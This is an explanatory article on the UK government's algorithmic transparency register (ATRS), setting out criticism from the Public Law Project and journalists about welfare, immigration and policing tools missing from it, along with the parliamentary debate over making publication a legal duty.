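# Criticism of the UK government's algorithm register by the Public Law Project and journalists

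## What the official algorithm register asks departments to publish

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is the UK government's template for describing the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. The name also covers the register on GOV.UK that holds the finished descriptions. Each entry, or ATRS record, covers one tool. The government launched the standard in November 2021 as a voluntary scheme and announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use it. The Public Law Project, a legal charity that works to hold public bodies to account, and journalists at the Guardian and elsewhere have compared the register with the tools public bodies actually use, and have found welfare, immigration and policing tools missing from it.

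The critics' main concern is how a person can find out that software helped decide something about them. A program may have picked out a benefit claim for extra checks, a couple's notice of marriage for investigation or a name for a police check, and the person affected may never hear of it. The usual term is automated decision-making (ADM), which covers software that informs an official's decision as well as software that makes the decision alone. Even a perfect register would only partly address the concern, because each record describes a tool rather than individual cases. A claimant could learn that a department scores claims for risk, but not whether a score delayed her own claim.

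### From voluntary template to requirement

The Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a unit that ministers had created in the Cabinet Office in early 2021 to direct digital and data policy across government, led the work on the standard with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an expert body inside government. CDEI had wanted a stronger scheme. Its earlier review of bias had recommended a mandatory duty on public bodies that use algorithms to support significant decisions about individuals, according to the Cabinet Office's press release for the launch, *UK government publishes pioneering standard for algorithmic transparency* (2021). The subject was already controversial. In 2020 an algorithm that estimated grades for pupils who could not sit exams during the pandemic had favoured those at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026), an article on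 the OECD's AI policy website, lists this among the cases that show why a standard is necessary.

The two bodies and the research firm BritainThinks ran three weeks of focus groups and online discussions to learn what the public wanted to know. In the last session, participants designed their own transparency measures. The template still has the two tiers that this work recommended, which the Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) describes as basic information for everyone and more detailed information for experts, campaigners and the press.

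At the same time, the government was considering a legal duty to report. The minister Lord Agnew told Parliament that it had consulted on what mandatory reports should contain and whether to allow exemptions (Hansard, *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency*, 2021). The Public Law Project (2021) devoted part of its response to that proposal. Ministers later dropped the proposal, as an article in the Law Gazette noted, and went ahead with the voluntary template.

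The Data Standards Authority, which endorses common data standards for government, approved the ATRS. The first approved version dates from January 2023, according to a parliamentary answer by Alex Burghart, then a Cabinet Office minister, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2024). On 6 February 2024, the government announced that it would make the ATRS "a requirement for all government departments" and planned to extend it to the broader public sector over time, the trade news site UKAuthority reported in *Whitehall departments to conform to algorithm transparency standard*. By May it was working through the 16 largest ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, according to the minister Saqib Bhatti in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The government published the detailed rules on 17 December 2024 in the *Algorithmic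 Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024).

CDDO closed during the rollout. It had moved from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2024 (Say, *Government digital functions move to DSIT*). At the start of 2025, its ATRS staff and their DSIT colleagues became one team in an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS), according to GDS's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). In July 2026 the government announced that it would break up DSIT. *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moves GDS to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and responsibility for public sector AI adoption to the Cabinet Office. It does not mention the ATRS. If the register stays with GDS, the staff who ask departments for records will no longer work in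 the same department as those who promote AI to them.

### Who must publish

The requirement applies to all ministerial departments, to non-ministerial departments such as HMRC, and to some arm's-length bodies, which are public organisations that work at a distance from ministers. The arm's-length bodies covered are executive agencies and non-departmental public bodies that provide public or frontline services or routinely deal with the public. These include HM Land Registry and the prison and probation service, but probably not the National Infrastructure Commission. The policy excludes any organisation that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover.

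Police forces and local councils are not on the list. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the ATRS as recommended for them and the rest of the public sector, so a force or council that publishes nothing breaks no rule. Some have taken part anyway. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2024), a post by the Responsible Tech Adoption Unit (formerly CDEI), names police forces and local government among the bodies that tried the standard out, and Camden Council in London has published a record of RentSense, which identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. A risk-scoring system that the Home Office runs on individual cases needs a record, but a police force could use the same system without publishing one.

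### Finding a tool and testing it against the scope rule

A department starts by mapping its own tools. It names an official as its single point of contact, who is supposed to find every relevant tool in the organisation and see that someone writes a record for it. Officials elsewhere have no complete list to check the result against. Ian Murray, then a minister at DSIT, told Parliament in February 2026 that there was "no single mandated reporting mechanism that centrally tallies every operational tool". Earlier that month, when an MP asked him whether the government kept a register of AI systems, he pointed to the ATRS. Both answers appear in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The nearest thing to a full list of government algorithms is therefore the register whose completeness the critics dispute, and a tool that its own department overlooks can stay off it unnoticed.

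Under the scope rule, a record is compulsory for each tool the department finds that either has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the general public. The first test is broad. Influence is significant where the tool "meaningfully assists, supplements, or fully automates" the process, even if it only sorts or scores cases for a human to decide. A process has public effect if, for example, it has a legal or economic impact on people, affects their rights or helps determine whether they receive a benefit. The nationality and location of the people affected make no difference, which matters for immigration tools.

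The examples in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* show which tools are in scope. They include a tool that scores the risk of harm associated with a detainee, a customs scan that helps to decide whom to search, and a face-matching model for passport applicants. A model that forecasts overall demand for a service is out of scope because it isn't used to make decisions about individuals. A civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings is also out of scope. The same software can be in or out of scope depending on how it is used. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record when it digitises an archive, but probably does when it reads paper application forms, because an applicant might lose out if it misreads their handwriting.

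Some of these judgements are harder than they look. The policy excludes an algorithm that decides whether two records belong to the same person, and gives cleaning up a database as the example. If the department then used the matches to look for fraud, the policy's reasoning about context would seem to bring the tool back into scope. The department is responsible for noticing that the use has changed.

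The requirement to publish begins when a tool reaches the beta or pilot stage, so a department can design and build one without publishing anything. When a department retires a tool that already has a record, it should update the record to show this.

### What a record contains

The government's guidance for public bodies, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), works through the template for a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places. The sample answers show roughly how much a full record would reveal.

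| Part of the record | What the public body has to provide | The fictional council's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: summary | Name, short plain description, web address, team email | A tool that helps to assign children to schools |
| Tier 2: owner | Team, senior official responsible, suppliers and their access to data | The admissions team, with a supplier that built the tool |
| Tier 2: rationale | Scope, benefits, previous process, alternatives | Saves five staff four weeks' work each; replaces spreadsheets that depended on one employee |
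| Tier 2: decision process | What the tool shows staff, human review, scale of use, training, appeals | About 3,000 allocations a year; staff can override them; families have two weeks to appeal |
| Tier 2: technical details and data | System design, models, performance, datasets, sensitive attributes | One model estimates travel times and another applies the admissions rules; the data include sex, religion and disability |
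| Tier 2: risks | Impact assessments, known risks and what the body does about them | Data protection and equality assessments, with links; travel times may be wrong |

The layout has since changed slightly. The current *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), last updated in May 2025, has one Tier 1 sheet for the general public and eight Tier 2 sheets for specialists. It also now separates the data developers used to build a model from the data the model processes in daily use.

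Two of the Tier 2 entries directly concern discrimination. The fictional council links to its equality impact assessment, which is a public body's written analysis of how a policy or tool affects the groups that equality law protects. It also reports a test of "demographic parity", which checks whether children from different groups get their preferred schools at similar rates, and it adjusts the model if the score for sex or religion falls below 0.85. A real department that followed the example would tell outsiders a good deal. However, the ATRS requires departments to disclose their tests, not to run any. The guidance asks bodies to describe "any bias and fairness evaluation you have undertaken", so a department that has undertaken none can truthfully complete the field by saying so.

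Most teams take three to five hours to write the record once the lead official has gathered the information. Clearance may take longer, since data ethics staff, lawyers, press officers and senior managers may need to approve the text, and the guidance warns teams to expect media attention. The department then emails the record to the ATRS team, which checks that the language is clear and that every applicable field is filled in. This check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", so the reviewers do not examine whether the tool works or treats people fairly. They publish the record on GOV.UK after any corrections. The guidance recommends that departments review their records every few months.

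### Freedom of information and the exemptions

Anyone who finds no record can still request information that a public authority holds under the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act 2000. The authority may refuse only under an exemption or limit set out in the Act. Section 12 lets it refuse when answering would cost too much, and section 14 when the request is vexatious. Section 43 protects commercial interests, and section 31 protects information whose release would be likely to harm, among other things, the prevention of crime or the control of immigration. Sections 31 and 43 carry a public interest test, so the authority must also weigh the case for disclosure against the harm. It may refuse to confirm or deny that it holds the information if even admitting this would do damage. A requester who disagrees can ask the authority to review its decision, then complain to the Information Commissioner,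 the independent regulator, and then appeal to a tribunal. The weakness of FOI as a way to discover algorithms is that the requester has to suspect that a tool exists before asking about it.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) takes its exemptions from the Freedom of Information (FOI) Act. A department has to imagine that someone has made an FOI request for its complete record of a tool. It publishes the whole record if it would release everything, removes or makes vaguer any passages it would black out, and publishes no record if it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists. The Act's limits on cost and vexatious requests don't apply, since one record per tool is a small and predictable burden.

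Officials expect complete secrecy to be rare. The common worry is gaming, where people who know what triggers a flag change their behaviour or answers to avoid it. The usual remedy is to give less detail, such as the general type of data instead of the dataset names. Where a whole field has to stay blank, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* recommends marking it as exempt and giving a general reason. One of its two model entries weighs the public interest and cites a section of the Act, while the other reads only "EXEMPT: National security". The policy is stricter on commercial secrecy and states that firms selling such tools to government should be comfortable with this level of openness.

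The imaginary request lacks the right of challenge that gives FOI its force. Someone whose real request is refused can take the refusal to the Commissioner. Here the department both asks and answers the question, and the policy sets out no way for an outsider to challenge the answer. If the department withholds the whole record, outsiders may not know there was anything to challenge. They can still send a real FOI request if they have heard of the tool from somewhere else.

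### A rule without a statute

No Act of Parliament requires any of this. When a parliamentarian asked in 2023 about the case for a statutory duty, the government replied that the ATRS was still "a maturing standard", according to the answer published on Parallel Parliament. Murray confirmed in his February 2026 answer that it remained "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement". The government enforces it through spending controls, the checks a digital project must pass before it gets its money. A team that requests a budget for a tool within scope must first commit to publishing a record. This should work reasonably well for new projects, but it gives officials much less leverage over a tool that a department bought years ago and keeps running without asking for more money.

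## The Public Law Project's own register and its case for a legal duty

The Public Law Project (2023) opened its own register of government algorithms, Tracking Automated Government (TAG), on 9 February 2023 with 41 tools. By the charity's count, the official register, the ATRS, covered only six at the time. The tools in TAG came from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), police forces, local councils and the exams regulator Ofqual. Departments don't write the entries, so each one contains only what outsiders have found out.

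### How the charity finds and describes a tool

Mia Leslie, a researcher at the charity, explained to barristers in Counsel magazine that the search often starts with vague wording. Guidance for caseworkers may mention "decision support", or an inspector's report may describe cases "flagged" for review without explaining who or what flagged them. Another clue is a department making more decisions than its staff could plausibly have made in the time.

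The researchers then look for impact assessments. A data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of using people's personal data, may reveal an automated step. An equality impact assessment may show where the tool fits in and which groups it affects. Public bodies have no general duty to publish either, so the charity makes FOI requests for them. Departments sometimes refuse or black out long passages. Someone who suspects that a tool affected her can also make a subject access request, which obliges an organisation to hand over the data it holds about her, and ask whether software played a part, but the answer covers only her own case. Other material came from investigations by journalists, campaign groups and academics, according to the Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent*.

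The Home Office's visa streaming tool, which the department had suspended before the TAG register opened, shows how much these sources can reveal. Public Law Project's *Governance of AI* (2023), a submission to a Commons committee, pieces together an account of the tool. It rated applications for entry clearance red, amber or green, and "suspect nationality" was one of the factors behind a red rating. Officials examined red applications more sceptically, took longer over them and refused them more often. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the campaign group Foxglove brought a legal challenge against the tool's use of nationality, arguing that it amounted to racial discrimination.

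The figures came from official inspections. At a visa centre in Croydon in 2019, officials refused 45% of African visitor applications with a red rating and 0.5% of those with a green one. The borders inspector found potential evidence of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. The refusal rates don't show whether officials did so, because accurate ratings would also produce a gap between red and green. Still, a lawsuit and some inspection reports had revealed who used the tool, what it did, one of its main criteria and whom it might disadvantage.

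A TAG entry records the same kinds of information: the public authority, how the tool works, the factors it relies on and any known unequal impact. It also carries warnings where there is a risk of discrimination, and where the public body has done no equality or data protection assessment. The warnings about missing assessments need some care, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether the body did no assessment or did one and didn't release it.

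The charity also rates each tool's transparency as low, medium or high. A low rating does not mean that a tool is harmful. In *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*, Stuart reported the charity's figures for 2 August 2024 on rightsnet, a website for welfare rights advisers. The charity had rated 38 of 55 tools low, 16 medium and one high. It rated five of DWP's seven tools low, including pilots that looked for fraud and error in claims involving housing, capital, self-employment and whether claimants were living together.

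According to the same figures, 46 of the tools (83.6%) "were only uncovered or more fully understood" through FOI requests. This figure combines tools that nobody outside government knew about with tools that were already known but poorly understood, so it doesn't show how many would have stayed secret without FOI. Public equality assessments, which cover the effect on protected groups, existed for 49.1% of the tools, leaving 28 without one.

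### What the two counts show

The TAG register had grown to 55 tools by October 2023. The ATRS had seven records in March 2024 and nine that October, when Leslie (2024), in *Around the world in AI regulation*, quoted her colleague Caroline Selman as saying that Public Law Project knew of 75 algorithms. The TAG register still listed 55 in 2025, according to the charity's *Public law litigation in the automated state*, so it had evidently fallen behind what the charity knew. The unchanged total probably reflects the limited time a small charity can spend on research, and it is poor evidence that public bodies stopped adopting tools.

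The two registers cover different things, so subtracting one total from the other doesn't give the number of missing records. The charity's register includes tools used by police forces and councils, which have never had to publish ATRS records. The official register includes tools that only interact with the public. One example in the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* is a council chatbot that directs people to the right web page without making any decision about them. The official total can therefore rise a lot even if no welfare or immigration tools are added.

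Tesseract Academy's later *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136 ATRS records from 73 public bodies. That is 81 more than the number of tools in the Public Law Project's register, but the difference doesn't show that the government's register is complete.

Neither register shows how many tools are in use. The charity told the Commons committee that there were doubtless many more than it had collected. In 2023 the government admitted in a written answer, available on Parallel Parliament, that it had "no comprehensive view" of the tools public authorities were using.

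The TAG register provides much better evidence about particular departments. The Public Law Project's *The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard and the need for a statutory duty* (2024), written with its allies, pointed out that as of March 2024 neither the Home Office nor DWP had ever submitted a record to the government's register. Both had tools on the TAG register. This gap existed however the tools were counted, and it concerned two departments whose decisions can take away people's income or their right to stay in the country. It wasn't yet good evidence of rule-breaking, because the requirement to publish was a month old and the detailed scope rules were still nine months away. But it did show that more than two years of asking departments to volunteer records had produced none from either of them.

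### The argument for a duty

The charity's core argument, which its legal director Ariane Adam gave at the launch, is that people who don't know a system exists can't find out whether it treats them unlawfully. In her words, "you can't challenge it to put it right". She added that a tool's use often comes to light only through strange patterns, which individuals can rarely document.

The submission to the Commons committee gives the example of the Work Rights Centre, an advice charity for migrants and others. Since August 2021, the centre had heard from 39 people whose Universal Credit payments had stopped. Thirty-five were Bulgarian, although the centre also advised Romanian, Ukrainian, Polish and Spanish speakers. An individual claimant would have seen only her own stopped payment. Even the centre, which could see the pattern, couldn't tell whether software had caused it, and word of mouth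 among Bulgarian claimants might explain part of the pattern.

Data protection law offers limited help. Since 5 February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, anyone subject to a significant decision made by software alone has had the right to receive information about the decision, respond to it, get a human to intervene and contest the result. But Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these safeguards don't apply where a human is meaningfully involved, even if the software strongly influences the outcome. They may well not cover a fraud model that picks out claims for an official to investigate.

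Huq argues that the common law can fill part of the gap. Public authorities already have a duty to make reasonable inquiries before making decisions, and in his view this should include asking whether an AI system is suitable and reliable if they rely heavily on it. This argument would be useful in court, but a claimant could make it only after learning that the official had used AI.

People therefore need to know about a tool to challenge it, but that may not be enough. With funding from the Nuffield Foundation, the charity is researching what information people need to bring a successful case, and at what stage.

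### What the charity wants the law to require

The Public Law Project's demands have grown over time. In November 2021 it asked for compulsory reporting on high-risk systems "at minimum". A few months later, in *The Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2022), it insisted that simple algorithms should count as well as machine learning. By January 2023 it wanted a statutory duty covering every tool involved in decisions with a potential public effect, including those used by private organisations that carry out public functions.

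Its most important proposal would stop departments deciding for themselves what to leave out of a record. They would have to give all the information to the register's operator, who would decide what to withhold from the public. Nobody could keep the existence of a tool secret. People who disagreed with a decision to withhold details could ask an independent regulator, such as the Information Commissioner, to review it, as they already can under FOI.

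The charity also wants records to list the criteria a tool uses, and it has invited the government to consider publishing "executable versions", which are working copies that let people change the inputs and see how the result changes. For example, a claimant could discover that she would have succeeded if she had earned more. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports had obtained enough information to build such a copy of a Dutch welfare fraud algorithm.

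The idea of publishing an executable version is hard to reconcile with the charity's own answer to worries about gaming. The charity cites the legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg, who argue that effective gaming requires fairly extensive information about the features an algorithm uses and how it combines them. An executable version would let people work out much of this information. The charity has a better reply for fixed characteristics such as nationality or age, which nobody can change to suit an algorithm. For a model that relies on what claimants write on a form, the case for publishing criteria is much stronger than the case for publishing a working copy.

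### The demand in Parliament

The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee had already recommended making participation in the ATRS mandatory in March 2022. Two years later the Public Law Project and more than 30 other signatories, including trade unions, academics and a bishop, asked ministers to put the standard into the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. They were responding to the government's promise of a "requirement" that would exist only in guidance. The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election.

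Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, then introduced a bill in September 2024. It would have required public authorities to complete an impact assessment and a transparency record before deploying a tool, tell the public when software wholly or partly made a decision, and give affected people meaningful information about it. It also covered monitoring, staff training and redress. At the second reading that December, reported in Hansard's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill* (2024), he pointed to the 55 tools on the TAG register as evidence and complained that the ATRS had no compliance mechanism. He also cited a warning from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research body, that the only safeguards around automated decisions were in data protection law.

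Even sympathetic peers saw practical difficulties. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, thought that "algorithmic" could cover almost any process and that it was unrealistic to reassess systems for every update when they often change daily. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired the design panel for the government's new digital centre, said that Canada had found similar rules burdensome and that they took a lot of staff time. Clement-Jones, who had modelled his bill on the Canadian directive, called it "perfectly practical".

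Baroness Jones of Whitchurch replied for the government that legislation was not necessary "at this time". She told peers that ministers had chosen a policy mandate so that they could keep testing and improving the standard, and that more records would appear within weeks. She added that the ATRS already overlapped considerably with an impact assessment, because it covers risks and alternatives, and that data protection law protected people subject to solely automated decisions.

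Her point about flexibility has some merit, since officials have revised the template several times. But a statute could impose the duty to publish and leave the template's contents to guidance. Her other arguments are weaker. The ATRS doesn't require departments to assess anything, and the protections she mentioned don't apply to the many tools that advise officials, which the bill would have covered.

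The bill reached its third reading in the Lords in February 2025, but no statutory duty followed. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which peers were debating in the same months, didn't create one either.

The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, has included public sector automated decision-making in its 14th programme. In reasons quoted by Local Government Lawyer, the Commission says that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and it thinks judicial review is poorly suited to examining automated decisions. If that is right, even a complete register would help people discover a tool but leave them with only a clumsy way to challenge it. The government would have to be willing to legislate for any recommendations to take effect.

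The critics received their strongest official support on 14 September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. Organisations deploying AI with significant effects on people would have "an obligation to state when AI systems are being used" and to explain the purpose, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). The committee's own summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement.

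This is wider than the charity's demand in that it would also bind private companies. But it could be narrower in another way, because the committee's proposals concern AI, and some public bodies sort people using a short list of fixed rules that a bill might not define as AI. The charity has argued since 2022 that such tools need the same openness.

The government had two months, until 14 November, to respond to the Joint Committee. On 23 September the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told a different committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but he did not commit to any of them. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), posted on 1 December and signed by the Public Law Project's chief executive, complained to the Prime Minister that no response had appeared.

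## What journalists found missing, and how ministers replied

In October 2023 the Guardian reported that at least eight government departments and several police forces were using AI, especially in decisions about welfare, immigration and criminal justice. Its reporters started with both the official register and the Public Law Project's, because only six organisations had records on the official one. They then sent freedom of information requests to every government department and police authority, so they didn't need to suspect a particular tool first.

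The count of eight is a minimum because many bodies cited exemptions and withheld details. A department missing from the count may have had no AI or may not have disclosed it. The answers also depended on what each body considered AI, and some may have left out programs that score cases using a few fixed rules.

Some of the uses were fairly harmless. *Revealed* (Mitchell, 2023), the Independent's account of the investigation, mentions electronic passport gates and NHS software that identified patients who should shield during the pandemic, but also a benefit fraud detection system and the Home Office's sham marriage tool, which flagged some nationalities more than others. Benefit claimants can't see a fraud algorithm at work the way travellers can see a machine reading their passports. Marion Oswald, a law professor who had sat on the government's data ethics advisory board, told the Guardian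 that people "don't have the opportunity to challenge" such tools.

The government had no list of its own to compare with the newspaper's. In a written answer published on UK Parliament's website in November 2023, DSIT said that each public body identified its own uses of AI and that DSIT "does not identify and track these".

### Suspended benefits and a fraud algorithm

The welfare finding rested largely on the suspicions of Kate Osamor, a Labour MP in London, who linked the suspension of Bulgarian claimants' benefits to an algorithm that DWP used to detect fraud. The Work Rights Centre had noticed a similar pattern among people whose Universal Credit had stopped, though the two sets of cases may overlap.

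The DWP denied that the algorithm took nationality into account. Greenberg reports in *Investigation Claims UK Government Using Bias AI* that the department described the system as still learning, and that it had admitted at a hearing that September that it did not fully understand the underlying algorithm. It nevertheless planned to spend £70 million on the technology over two years.

Even if DWP's denial was accurate, a model with no nationality field could still have flagged one nationality more than others if it used information that tends to go with nationality, such as how recently someone arrived in the country. To find out, DWP would have to compare how often the algorithm flagged claimants of different nationalities, and how often investigators then found something wrong. Osamor could count the people who came to her for help, but only DWP had the figures for everyone else. Computing's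 *AI bias uncovered in UK welfare system* reported that the department's own analysis did later find bias in its model for Universal Credit advances, but that doesn't show what happened to the Bulgarian claimants.

There is good evidence that DWP suspended the payments and that it used an algorithm to look for fraud. Osamor reasonably inferred that the two were connected, and DWP was much better placed than she was to confirm this or rule it out.

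The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, said that he had found no breach. His office, the ICO, had already held an inquiry into algorithms in welfare and social care. DWP wrote in its 2022–23 annual report that the ICO had found no evidence of "undue harm or financial detriment" to people in the benefits system, and had found enough meaningful human involvement in the processes it examined.

The ICO's blog post about the inquiry described a review of local councils, so someone sent an FOI request asking whether the regulator had looked at DWP at all. ICO (2023) replied that the inquiry had considered "any relevant systems" that DWP used. It released part of its closure record but withheld some of the key findings and the letter it had sent to DWP afterwards. One reason it gave was that DWP and others had supplied information in confidence, and it also cited section 31, part of which protects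 the work of regulators.

The ICO had access to material that outsiders have never seen, so its conclusion deserves some weight. But the public still can't tell which DWP systems it examined or how it looked for harm. The ICO enforces data protection law, whereas indirect discrimination, where a rule that applies to everyone disadvantages a protected group without justification, falls under equality law. A system can comply with one and still breach the other.

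### The facial recognition test

The evidence on policing was firmer because the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, had tested the facial recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police. This kind of software compares each face that passes a camera with the faces on a watchlist and scores how similar they are. If a score is above a threshold, the software alerts an officer. A lower threshold finds more of the people on the watchlist but also produces more false matches.

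The laboratory found the system mostly accurate. At lower thresholds, however, it wrongly matched at least five times more black people than white people.

Mitchell's summary, that the tool can make more mistakes with black faces than with white ones, leaves out the threshold. The result describes how the software performed in a test at particular settings. It does not mean that the Met had wrongly stopped five times as many black people, because the number of people wrongly stopped in the street would also depend on the threshold the police chose, how many people walked past and how carefully officers checked a match before acting on it. But the test did show that a force could make the system much less fair by changing the threshold.

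A completed record in the official register, the ATRS, could show the public how such a system performs and how the police use it, but police forces don't have to publish one. When someone asked DSIT in September 2024 for every record that police forces had submitted, it could name two. One described DARAT, a tool used by Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, and the other described West Midlands Police's analysis of sexual convictions. In its *Response* (2024), DSIT said that policing was "operationally independent from the government" and that all chief constables had signed a covenant on AI with many of the same features as the ATRS. The covenant may influence how forces behave, but the public can't use it to find out which tools a force has.

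### Nine records and 164 contracts

The Guardian returned to the register in November 2024, more than nine months after the government announced that departments must use it. No department had registered a tool in that time, and the register held nine records in all. *How is AI being used in UK government*, an article by the law firm Burges Salmon, counts two new records during 2024. If the Guardian was right, these must have come from other public bodies.

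The newspaper compared the nine records with 164 public contracts mentioning AI since February. This gave some idea of the level of interest in AI, but it is a poor way to estimate how many records were missing. A contract can mention AI and pay only for research, training or advice. The buyer may be a council or police force, which has no duty to publish, or the software may be outside the register's scope or still in development.

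Counting contracts also misses many tools. A department may build its own model without signing a contract, and the count left out anything departments bought before February 2024. Suppliers may describe a product as analytics or risk scoring without mentioning AI. The true number of missing records could have been well below 164 or, less probably, above it.

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) gives a better comparison, because the public spending watchdog surveyed government bodies about the AI they were using, not what they had bought. They reported 74 uses already in operation. Horton's *AI not widely used in government* (2024) notes that 87 bodies responded in autumn 2023, and that the 37% with AI in use typically had one or two examples each. Another 37% were piloting or planning it, according to the National Audit Office. Burges Salmon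 reports that 57% named the risk of inaccurate outputs, for instance because of bias.

The 74 uses in the survey were about eight times the number of records on the register a year later. At least two of those records came from police forces, which were not required to publish them. The true shortfall could have been larger or smaller, since the survey included internal uses that needed no record and left out algorithms that would not be called AI. But the survey makes it hard to believe that departments had registered nothing because they had no tools that needed a record.

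A better excuse was that the government still hadn't published the detailed scope rules, so the officials running the scheme were partly responsible for the delay.

Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, told the Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms. He accepted that the public had a right to know when the government used algorithms on its behalf. His department promised to publish more records shortly.

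### The records of December 2024

Fourteen records appeared on 17 December 2024, together with the scope rules. Nine came from departments and five from other public bodies, according to the list in the government's press release, *New records detail how AI helps government make quick, accurate decisions*. Kyle described the release as one of the government's "bold steps".

The Home Office published its first record, for the Complexity Application Routing Solution – Visits. The name suggests software that sorts visitor visa applications by how complicated they are, so this was close to what the critics had wanted to see. Most of the other records covered much less controversial tools. The Department for Business and Trade has one that predicts which of more than five million registered companies export goods, so officials can offer them help. Other records described chatbots, a pension calculator,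 a lesson assistant for teachers and software that improves job adverts.

DWP published nothing that day and later put one tool on the register. When that was its only entry, Novara Media's *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* counted between nine and 12 AI technologies in use at the department, based on the Public Law Project's register, FOI documents and DWP's own accounts. This comparison is more informative than the one with 164 contracts because both figures cover the same department. Some of the nine to 12 may have fallen outside the scope rule, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them did.

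### From 33 records to 157

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, questioned the most senior officials from DSIT and the Cabinet Office on the subject on 30 January 2025 (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The register had 33 entries at about this time, according to the committee's findings as cited in CADE's *UK government's AI ambitions face critical gaps, warns public accounts committee*.

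The Public Accounts Committee published *Use of AI in government* (2025) on 26 March. According to Burges Salmon, the report concluded that slow progress on transparency and standards was jeopardising public trust, and asked DSIT to write within six months about how well departments were complying with the ATRS and how it would address the gaps. Computer Weekly quotes a senior official as warning that a government that failed to be "demonstrably trustworthy" would become a "blocker of progress" on AI. The permanent secretary's letter about the recommendations is dated 18 November 2025, almost eight months after the report, according to the list of publications in the committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2024).

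The register had grown to more than 70 records by May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs it. In July, GDS began offering public bodies support sessions to help them find their algorithmic tools and write the records.

| Date | Records | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Public Law Project |
| November 2024 | 9 | The Guardian |
| 17 December 2024 | 23 | The nine above plus the 14 new records |
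| Early 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee, as reported by CADE |
| May 2025 | Over 70 | Government Digital Service |
| Early 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| 23 November 2026 | 157 | The register on GOV.UK |

On 28 November 2025 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that public bodies had published "over 36" records, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). This was literally true, but GDS had passed 70 records six months earlier. Someone had probably copied an old number into the answer. The mistake was small but odd, since the department runs the register and anyone can count the records on it.

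The government also set itself a narrow target for the end of 2025. Departments had to publish records for all the in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government met this target. The target excluded arm's-length bodies, even though the ATRS is compulsory for many of them, and any tool that a department had overlooked by March or adopted later.

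GDS nevertheless claimed that meeting the target "gives us a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. It can't have, because meeting the target meant that departments had worked through their own lists, which is useful, but nobody outside had checked those lists. ADM+S's *Most Australian government agencies aren’t transparent about how they use AI* describes a slight improvement in the UK after the Guardian's 2024 report, but says that many high-risk systems identified by civil society groups were still missing.

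Still, public bodies published nearly 150 records in the standard's fourth and fifth years, up from nine in the first three. The increase came after the government had published scope rules, set a deadline and given departments practical help, and after much embarrassing press coverage. It's hard to say which of these mattered most.

### A list of models

By late 2026 MPs were also asking which AI models the government used. In November the minister Stephanie Peacock answered that the government did not track this centrally and that the Cabinet Office was planning a repository.

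Earlier, in April 2025, an MP had asked which language models the public sector was using. The minister Feryal Clark pointed to the ATRS and said that its records showed a mixture of in-house and commercial systems, according to Parallel Parliament. But the ATRS lists tools, meaning the whole systems that officials use for particular jobs, while a model is the trained component that does the predicting or writing. The same language model might draft letters in one department and summarise asylum interviews in another. A tool can also contain several models, and one that applies fixed rules may contain no AI model.

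An inventory of models would help the government with questions about security and suppliers. If researchers found a serious flaw in a widely used model, officials could look up which departments had to replace it. The ATRS template covers models, but its records could give officials only part of the answer, because departments can withhold technical details and staff use many models for internal work that needs no record.

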